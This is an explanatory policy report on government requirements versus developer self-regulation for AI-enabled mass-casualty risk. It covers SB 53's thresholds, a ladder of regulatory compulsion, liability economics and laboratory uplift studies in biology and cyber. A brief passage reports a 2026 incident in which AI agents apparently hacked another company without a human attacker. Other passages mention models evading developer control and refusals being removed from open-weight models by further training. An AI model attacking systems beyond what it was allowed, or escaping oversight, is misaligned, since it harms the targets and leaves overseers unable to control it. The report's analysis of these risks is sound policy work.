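# Compulsory monitoring and safeguards against AI-enabled mass-casualty events: government requirements versus developer self-regulation

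## What counts as a mass-casualty event, and what monitoring and safeguards are

A mass-casualty event is a single incident that kills or seriously injures many people. Someone might cause one by releasing a pathogen or nerve agent, or by launching a cyberattack that cuts off a hospital's power or a city's water. Most people who would want to do this lack the skill, and the fear is that the most capable AI models could supply some of it. The companies that build these models have promised to watch for such misuse and block it. Some US states have begun to turn parts of those promises into law, and members of Congress have written bills that would go further. How much of this should governments require rather than leave to the developers?

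The most capable current general-purpose AI models are called frontier models, and the companies that train them are called frontier developers. The models learn from very large amounts of text and other data. They can answer questions in almost any field, write software and, with access to tools, carry out long tasks on their own. The American developers that matter most to the dispute are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

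Which models are "most capable" keeps changing, so lawmakers use a measurable threshold. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, together with a test of revenue or research spending. Computing power is easy to measure, but it will probably become a worse guide to danger every year. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less of it, in which case the law would have to test for capabilities directly. California's legislators acknowledge much the same in the preamble to SB 53.

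### The routes to mass casualties

SB 53 lists three ways an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe: it could give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it could evade the control of its developer or user. Anthropic's list includes biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. It also includes automated research and development, on the ground that this could speed up the other three.

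This report mainly covers misuse by people. It also covers loss of control where the same laws and incidents involve both, as they often do. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* recounts that many of the current bills followed a summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act without step-by-step human direction) hacked another company, Hugging Face. The article mentions no human attacker.

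The risk of misuse depends largely on uplift, which is how much more a person can do towards an attack with an AI model than with other tools, such as internet search. A model that only recites a textbook provides almost no uplift. SB 53 similarly excludes risks from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model.

### What a threshold does

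SB 53's duties concern "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident and by one of three listed routes. The duties apply even if nobody has died. The threshold determines which possible harms a developer must plan for, but not how good the plan must be.

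An attack that could kill 30 people falls below SB 53's threshold. So do ten unconnected attacks that kill ten people each, because the count is per incident. A cyberattack that hurts nobody but destroys $2 billion of property can qualify, so in that respect the legal category is wider than "mass-casualty event". In other respects it is narrower. On a plain reading, the statute does not reach a man who uses a model to plan a truck bombing that kills 60 people, because conventional explosives are not on its list and a human directed the attack. The statute covers cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, so the same reading seems to leave out a hacker who steers a model step by step through an attack on a water plant, which is a large gap for a law that names "malicious uses" among its concerns.

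The casualty threshold is a choice, because no fact about weapons determines it. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee describes an earlier version of the bill that set the threshold at more than 100 people, while a later Assembly analysis gives it as more than 50.

The same threshold can also have minor or major legal consequences. In SB 53, it determines what a developer must write about and report. Anthropic has since shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model under that bill only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk above the same 50-person or $1 billion threshold. A high threshold is easier to defend for blocking a model than for requiring a paragraph in a report.

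### Two things called monitoring

User monitoring means that a developer checks for misuse in what its users ask and do. Usually, software scans conversations and flags a small share of them, and staff review some of those. The company can then warn the user, close the account or, in rare cases, call the police.

In developer oversight, a government or an independent evaluator checks whether a developer ran its tests, whether its safeguards work and whether its public statements are true. An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests a model or audits a developer's safeguards.

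A person can favour user monitoring and oppose developer oversight, or the reverse, because the first reduces users' privacy and the second takes up companies' time and reduces their secrecy. A civil libertarian may want every AI laboratory inspected but object to anyone reading private conversations. A company may scan every conversation but object to audits. A law can also combine the two by having auditors check how well a developer monitors its users. SB 53 does not do this; it requires developers to publish, assess and report, but not to monitor users. If a developer catches a user asking for help with a pathogen, that request alone is not a reportable incident under the statute.

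Confusingly, "monitoring" can also mean watching models for behaviour that violates human intent. Lehane (2026) uses it this way in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, which sets out OpenAI's policy positions and calls monitoring the most urgent place to start. Support for this kind of monitoring is only weak evidence of support for developers reading their customers' requests or letting the government read their test results.

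### The safeguards

A safeguard is a measure that keeps a model from giving dangerous help.

- Trained refusal: the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests.
- Data filtering: the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.
- Filters on requests and answers: a separate program reads the traffic and blocks what looks dangerous.
- Restricted access: only customers whom the developer has vetted can use the riskiest capabilities.
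- Account enforcement: the developer acts on what user monitoring turns up and shuts out people who misuse the model.
- Security: the developer protects the model's trained parameters from theft, because a thief can strip away most of the other measures.

Some protection comes from outside the AI companies. Lehane endorses a California bill that would require sellers of synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards, which would hinder an attacker whichever AI model he had used.

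Most of these measures work only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. The download does not include the filters or user monitoring, and further training can weaken or remove the model's refusals.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and which safeguards they call for. Where no law requires it, the framework is a voluntary public commitment that the developer is free not to make or keep. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Supporters of self-regulation can point out that no legislature could revise its rules that quickly, while supporters of government requirements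 can point out that no outsider could have stopped a revision that weakened the policy.

### The ladder of compulsion

Laws can press on a developer with more or less force. It helps to think of five rungs.

1. **Disclosure.** The developer must publish its safety framework and summaries of its tests. SB 53 works mainly on this rung, with a twist: a large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes. The promise becomes enforceable while its content stays the developer's own.
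2. **Incident reporting.** The developer must tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
3. **Independent audit.** An outside evaluator must check the developer's work. Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. For the advocacy group behind Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the lack of this rung is the central fault of the California law, whose enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.
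4. **Required safeguards.** The law itself says what protection a model must have, or how safe it must be. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House, would oblige developers to keep the technical means to shut their systems down.
5. **Stop power.** An authority may halt the release or use of a model. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. Anthropic's draft is more cautious. It would let the Commerce Department only ask a federal judge.

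A bill can skip rungs, as the FRONTIER Act does by combining incident reports and audits with stop power. The important step is from the third rung to the fourth, where the decision about how much safety is enough passes from the developer to someone else. On the first three rungs, others only observe.

Voluntary schemes can copy the lower rungs. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes. Each company is to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the controls, engage an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee this work. On paper that reaches the third rung. But the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, and because it is not a law, a company that dropped its auditor would be breaking only a promise.

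In the United States, federal law can also preempt, or displace, state law. A federal statute that required only disclosure and preempted state laws would move Illinois from the third rung down to the first.

### Who holds which position

The case for compulsion is that the victims of an attack would mostly be strangers to the developer, that its rivals gain when it spends time on safety, and that outsiders cannot see whether its safeguards work. A voluntary promise is therefore least reliable when keeping it would hurt the developer most. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asks for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that technology executives cannot police themselves, the Associated Press reported in December in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing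 AI’s worst harms* (2026). David Robinson, until recently a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said the accord "is no substitute for hard law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

Supporters of self-regulation argue that developers understand their models better than any agency does and can change a filter in days. They add that requiring government approval would delay American developers but not Chinese ones. They also say that rules only the largest companies can afford would protect those companies from competition. That is a form of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" at the signing. His adviser David Sacks has made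 the argument at greatest length. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan and admiring piece, quotes him calling pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for their licences. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic".

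Sacks wants product liability to discipline developers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and opposes self-policing, points out in *Slippery slop* that product liability already applies to AI companies. She says Congress should also consider compulsory testing. So they differ mostly over whether the law should intervene before harm occurs as well as after it.

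Some developers take a position in between. OpenAI wants compulsory national rules, and Lehane writes that the AI-accelerated development of AI "demands more than voluntary commitments". However, the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, whereas the government could under Anthropic's plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as the sharpest difference between the two. A month after Lehane's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for a "lighter touch regulatory stance" in an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026).

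Anthropic has moved the other way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post, by 30 November he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as release. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist suspects that the industry welcomes only the regulation it has designed, and Sacks, from the opposite camp, suspects the same of Anthropic.

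Some people reject the choice between government requirements and developer self-regulation. The Associated Press reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human level, and that a new group called Irreplaceable wants all frontier AI development to halt.

Congress has passed none of the bills. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will take control in January, while Trump remains president. Lawmakers have not agreed on preemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act to displace only weaker state laws, and that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the change.

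## Economic theory: when a developer's own incentives fall short, and when a rule does

Sacks and Khan disagree about whether the law should apply before harm occurs as well as after it. Economists have studied the same choice for polluters, drivers and nuclear plants. They start from external harm, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. Most victims of an attack would be strangers to the developer. The developer therefore pays the whole cost of a safeguard but gets only part of the benefit, so it will tend to spend too little on safeguards.

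Liability is meant to correct this. In the standard model (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*), a firm spends x on care, and more care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes the total expected cost, x + p(x)h. A firm that must always pay h faces the same total, so it chooses that level without an official having to specify it.

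### When the harm is larger than the firm

The argument fails when h exceeds what the firm can pay. In an example with invented numbers, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve that chance and save society an expected $500 million a year, so it is worth buying. But the developer can pay at most $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. The developer does not buy the safeguard, because it would save the firm only $50 million a year and cost $300 million.

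Lawyers call a firm "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that considers building a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may spend too little on safety once the plant is running. The AI equivalents are releasing a model that should not be released and putting too few safeguards on a released model.

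In the example, the developer would need to be worth $600 billion before the safeguard paid for itself. That assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts counted this safeguard as due care, buying it would free the developer from liability altogether, and $300 billion would be enough. Shavell proves more generally that negligence gives stronger incentives. But judges would have to know what due care is, and for AI safeguards they would have to ask much the same experts as a regulator would.

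### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) lists four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it caused, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Developers mostly know more than regulators about the relevant facts, which is a reason to let them choose their own safeguards. A developer knows what its model can do, who uses it and how much each safeguard slows the service or annoys customers. An agency would learn much of this late, and from the developer. But *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) includes a version in which the regulator knows something about the risk that firms do not, and a rule can then correct firms that underestimate the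 danger. Governments probably know more than AI companies about who is trying to obtain pathogens.

Liability is weakest for the worst events because even a large developer could not pay for the harm. It could probably compensate the families of 60 victims, enough deaths to pass the threshold in California's SB 53, but not the victims of a pandemic.

Lawsuits are also uncertain. Shavell notes that victims may never sue when a harm is hard to trace or widely dispersed. After a biological attack, they would have to show that this developer's model helped the attacker and that the help mattered. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer would have no record of it. In the example above, a 50% chance of escaping suit would cut the developer's saving from $50 million to $25 million. Fear of lawsuits could also give a company a reason to monitor its users less,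 because its logs of what they asked could become evidence against it.

A regulatory agency costs money every year, whereas courts cost money only after harm has occurred. This is an advantage of liability, but court cases are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that each dollar a victim receives costs a dollar or more to administer. Very few companies train frontier models, so inspecting all of them would cost little compared with a $1 trillion loss.

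The conditions do not all favor the same approach, and their importance depends on the scale of the harm. In the working-paper version of *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell suggests that the law should directly constrain activities that pose major hazards to health and the environment. A pathogen release fits that description much better than bad tax advice from a chatbot.

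### Repairing liability

Some people would rather reform liability than replace it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts hold developers strictly liable and award punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of uninsurable catastrophe, and that the law require developers to carry insurance.

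In the example, full insurance at a fair price would cost the developer $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $500 million with it. The developer would therefore spend $300 million on the safeguard to save $500 million in premiums, which is also in society's interest. Most of the premium would cover losses that the developer could otherwise leave to the victims, so it would not buy the insurance unless it were compulsory.

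The insurer must also be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Shavell points out that if an insurer cannot see how well a utility trains its nuclear operators, the insurance weakens the utility's motive to train them. An AI insurer could easily check that a filter exists, but would find it much harder to check that the filter stops a determined biologist. It is also hard to imagine any insurer selling a policy that pays out $1 trillion.

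Punitive damages avoid that last problem by charging the developer for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Suppose the same carelessness has a 2% chance each year of causing a minor accident. Adding $45 billion to the damages for that accident would raise the developer's expected liability by $900 million a year, exactly the part of the expected catastrophe loss that bankruptcy would let it escape. If the safeguard halved both risks, the developer would now buy it. But the court would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and use that estimate to justify a $45 billion award. The scheme also needs a minor accident to come first, so courts could not impose these damages in time if the first harm a model enabled was one person killing thousands.

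### The race between developers

So far the developer has made its choice alone, but in practice it has rivals. Wildeford's February 2025 post *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all kept up strong safety practices, but a company that ignores them moves faster and spends less. A game with two developers shows the logic. Developer A's payoff comes first in each cell.

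| | B uses safeguards | B skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses safeguards** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A skips them** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B uses safeguards, developer A gets a payoff of 3 by using them and 4 by skipping them. If B skips them, A gets 1 by using them and 2 by skipping them. B faces the same payoffs, so each developer does better by skipping, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both used safeguards. A promise to use safeguards doesn't change these payoffs unless a developer loses something by breaking it.

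Skipping safeguards is always worth exactly 1 more than using them, so an expected penalty above 1 makes using them the better choice in every case. The fine must exceed 2 if an authority catches half of those who skip, and 10 if it catches one in ten. Larger fines can make up for weak oversight only up to the amount the company can pay, so the judgment-proof problem also applies here.

Self-regulation does better if the game repeats. Suppose each developer uses safeguards until the other skips them, and then skips them for good. Skipping then gains a developer 1 now and loses it 1 in every later round, so a developer does better by keeping its safeguards if it values each round at more than half the one before. This is a respectable theoretical case for voluntary commitments, but it requires that developers can see whether their rivals' safeguards are in place and that there is always a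 later round.

If one company could win the whole market for good, there would be no later round of competition. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model that kind of contest in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where several teams race to build the first transformative AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill in determining who wins. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This complicates the case for disclosure laws. Publishing evidence about safeguards may help rivals trust each other, but publishing evidence about capabilities may convince the company that is behind that it has to cut corners. In this model, the winning AI itself causes the disaster, so the result applies only by analogy to a customer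 who misuses an AI.

The game can also model the worry about China. If the rule cannot reach B, only A faces the penalty. A then uses safeguards and B skips them, so A's payoff falls from 2 to 1 and B's rises from 2 to 4. That alone does not make the rule a mistake, because the table leaves out an attack's potential victims, who may be safer with one careless developer than with two.

### What customers reward and what regulators do not know

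A defender of self-regulation can simply dispute the 4. If customers deserted a developer that skipped safeguards, so that skipping against a careful rival paid 2.5, both developers could settle on using them and neither would want to change. (Both skipping would remain stable too, so they would still need to start in the right place.)

Shavell notes that customers who know a product's risks perfectly will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives its maker the right incentive even without liability. This gives developers good reason to stop a model from leaking a client's files, but much less reason to stop it from helping a poisoner, because the client is not the victim. Clients, employees and investors might still shun a company whose model had helped to kill people. The company can suffer this loss of reputation even when no case could be proved in court, which partly makes up for lawsuits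 that are never brought. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the loss cannot match harm that exceeds that amount. Wildeford adds that the threat to a company's reputation works only while governments and the public are watching.

In Shavell's model, regulation also falls short because the regulator knows how risky firms are on average but cannot tell them apart. It therefore sets one standard for all, at the level that suits the average firm, so safer firms spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones spend too little. Similarly, a law that required the same biology filter of every frontier developer would waste money at a company whose model contains little biological knowledge and be too weak for the company whose model contains the most.

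Regulation still works better than liability in this model if firms are similar enough, or if they expect to pay for little enough of the harm they cause. Usually the best policy is to use both. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads riskier firms to exceed it. When firms expect to escape most of the cost, however, liability adds nothing, and only the standard makes them take more care. For AI, this suggests a modest rule backed by lawsuits for harms a developer could pay for, and a stricter rule for harms it could not.

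The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that both courts and regulators can misjudge whether a firm should have taken a precaution, and they find that the best arrangement depends partly on how competent each is. Letting regulation replace lawsuits may even be efficient if the activity's benefit to society exceeds the expected harm from too few precautions. If the rules are good, this is an argument for shielding compliant developers from lawsuits.

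### How a weak rule can backfire

A rule can also make a product less safe than it would be with no rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it, say for medical screening. The developer first chooses a level of safety, the specialist can then raise it, and the two share the revenue. Safer products earn more, but each further improvement in safety costs more than the last.

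In the simplest version of the model, with every cost and revenue parameter equal to 1 and revenue split evenly, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. If a regulator imposes a safety floor of 0.49 on the specialist alone, the developer spends nothing on safety, because it knows the specialist must reach the floor from any starting point. The specialist then provides all the safety and stops at 0.49. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, while the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing. With a floor of 0.38, the developer would also spend nothing, and safety would end up at 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor below the unregulated level reduces safety in this way whenever the two firms share revenue.

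The same model also contains a strong argument for regulation. If a rule requires 0.5 of the developer and 1 of the specialist, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms could not reach this result by a promise, because once the developer had invested its 0.5, the specialist could raise its own profit to about 0.31 by stopping at 0.75. That would cut the developer's profit to about 0.13, less than it earned with no agreement. A binding rule lets each firm rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly call for regulation, although regulatory capture would also explain it.

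When they added a second attribute, performance, and solved 49,686 versions of the game by computer, the pattern held. The floors that backfired were set just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist. Both firms gained from floors that fell on them about equally. The result is therefore evidence against the popular compromise of regulating the uses of AI but not the underlying models. It gives little reason to oppose a law like SB 53, whose duties fall on the frontier developers.

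The model has limited bearing on mass-casualty events. It has only one general-purpose developer, so there is no race. It has no victims outside the market, and the regulator enforces its floor perfectly. Most importantly, buyers in the model pay for safety. When a floor backfires, it is because the developer withdraws an investment that the market had rewarded. If buyers paid nothing for a particular safeguard, its unregulated level would be zero, so a floor could not reduce it.

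All these models show what follows from their assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true of AI. In the trillion-dollar example, the safeguard is worth its price only if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 0.06%. At 0.01%, it would cost $300 million and save society an expected $50 million, so a law requiring it would waste most of the money. The models don't provide that probability or show whether a real filter would halve the risk or barely change it. The racing game also doesn't show that developers actually skip safeguards when a rival does.

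### Waiting for voluntary practice to mature

If nobody knows these numbers yet, it may be wise to let developers experiment before the law sets requirements. Wildeford makes this case with some sympathy, arguing that good rules are hard to write when nobody has studied the harms well and the safeguards are new. He cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law whose full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that the law might have been expected to help. A voluntary trial shows whether a practice works before everyone has to follow it. In his account, this happened in aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and these practices later became the basis for federal rules.

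Voluntary practice can also gain legal force without a statute. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. Once most developers screen requests for help with pathogens, one that does not will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care. But weak precautions can also look reasonable to a court if most of the industry does no more.

Wildeford doubts that there will be enough time for this with AI, whereas aviation had decades. The older pattern also relied on learning from disasters, as when a dam failure that killed 78 people in 1911 led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. Waiting for a similar disaster involving a pathogen could mean far more deaths. He supports voluntary commitments as a start and asks governments to build the expertise to step in, probably earlier than they normally would.

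Legislating too late or too soon can be costly. In the invented example, each year without the safeguard costs society an expected net $200 million, while a law requiring a useless safeguard would cost $300 million a year until legislators repealed it. Which mistake is worse depends on how quickly voluntary practice is improving and how easily the law can change.

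## Experiments on how much AI helps an attacker

The economic models left open how likely a catastrophe is. The case for compulsion also assumes that AI models make one more likely, which researchers can test. They give two groups the same task, one with the internet and an AI model and the other with only the internet. The difference in results is called uplift. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a stand-in, such as a written plan, a set of exam questions or harmless laboratory work.

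### Tests on paper

Early studies found that AI models helped little. OpenAI gave 100 people questions about creating biological threats, and access to its GPT-4 model improved their accuracy slightly at most. At RAND, an American think tank, participants planned attacks with or without an AI model, and the plans did not differ significantly in viability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies, also describes a 2026 study that found a larger effect. On eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet.

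The Virology Capabilities Test consists of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% with no human involved. Novices apparently get much less out of a model than it can achieve alone. The newspaper adds that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments.

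But an attacker has to carry out the protocol. Written tests can't measure the tacit knowledge that much of laboratory work depends on, which people pick up by doing the work rather than reading about it.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups: 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless. Participants received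 training only in safety and, before the random assignment, in how to use AI models in general.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%).

With only nine successes, this result is very weak evidence. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The data are statistically consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter, multiplying it by 2.62, or anything in between. Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, the rate with AI could be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the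 odds.

The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This analysis was done after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance. Other results also suggest that AI helps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

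The trial makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, at least with mid-2025 models, but it does not make a moderate one unlikely. Whether a moderate effect is dangerous depends on factors the trial did not measure, above all how many people try to produce a pathogen. If AI raised the success rate by a factor of 1.4, from 6.6% to 9.2%, there would be two or three more successes at these steps for every hundred people who tried.

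The work was also easier than an attacker's in some ways. Participants had a stocked laboratory and did not need to obtain materials, set up equipment or hide what they were doing, and they did the tasks separately, without having to join them into one project. But they were paid volunteers with no particular reason to persist beyond eight weeks, they could not ask a person for help, and many used the models poorly. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

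### Clumsy hands or bad advice

If the novices in the AI group did so badly because they lacked tacit knowledge, better models may not help them much, but if the cause was the models' mistakes, that obstacle to an attack disappears as the models improve.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA-assembly task. Participants in this task first had to choose the right materials and method, which takes no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having asked for the right ones, but many had also asked for wrong ones and then used them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that only 29 began their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

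That rate for hands-on work is much higher than the headline result suggests. It probably overestimates the rate for everybody, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, bad advice clearly explains part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit where some of this work took place, also warns against relying on inexperience for security. Its paper *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet-only novices grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But few people completed the whole sequence,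 which is harder to reconcile with calling the barrier a myth.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The closest is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI developer. Reflection tested whether its new model, Beam, helps novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing model, does. The study had no laboratory component. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but that conclusion is too strong for a small sample with one extreme result. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials.

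### What developers found in their own models

Developers classify models without waiting for trials like these. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. One of these precautions was OpenAI's "High" rating in biology, in July 2025. Being unable to rule out such help requires much less evidence than showing that a model provides it, and the laboratory trial published seven months after the rating also did not show this.

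Anthropic rates a model CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the test report released with the model in June, Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 but not CB-2, which it called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same ratings. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, it also put that model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

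These findings don't contradict the trial, because the models are newer and a person with a basic technical background may be able to use advice that a novice can't. Well-resourced attackers differ even more from the people Hong and colleagues recruited. A state programme or a trained microbiologist already has laboratory skills, so an AI model has to supply only what is missing. In reflections published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the trial writes that studies of expert teams would be much harder. It is difficult to recruit the experts, to define success in research that nobody has done before, and to avoid creating new dangers. The public evidence is therefore weakest for the group that may be the most worrying.

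Outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word for how capable a model is, and the developer also sets the threshold for concern. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. By the company's own account, its models may give significant uplift and still fall short of the new threshold, though they might well have met the old one. The new wording may be better, since a good textbook could also "significantly help" an attacker. But a company that both tests its own models and can change the threshold is asking for a lot of trust, and this is a better argument for outside evaluators than anything in the uplift figures.

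OpenAI's newest tests are moving away from measuring how much a chatbot helps a novice. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of them. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an unpublished experiment will support, and in another it has to invent new methods in computational biology. In the third, by the firm Sequitur Research, the model carries out as much of a simulated laboratory workflow as it can on its own, with harmless organisms. If automated laboratories one day do the physical work, a novice's lack of skill will no longer be a safeguard. But a simulation leaves out the physical work, and 17 of the 29 trial participants who had workable materials and methods still failed at that stage.

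### Cyberattacks

Computer attacks are easier to study because the model can carry out the work itself and the test environment can closely resemble the real one. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than its earlier model Claude Opus 4.8, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview, on tests such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). By September, Anthropic was describing Mythos 5.1 and its general-release counterpart as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

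These tests measure capability rather than uplift, because they have no comparison group working without the model. A test can also omit defenders who would notice an intrusion and respond. To cause mass casualties, an attacker who had broken into a network would still have to reach the machines that run a hospital or a water plant and do damage that staff could not quickly undo.

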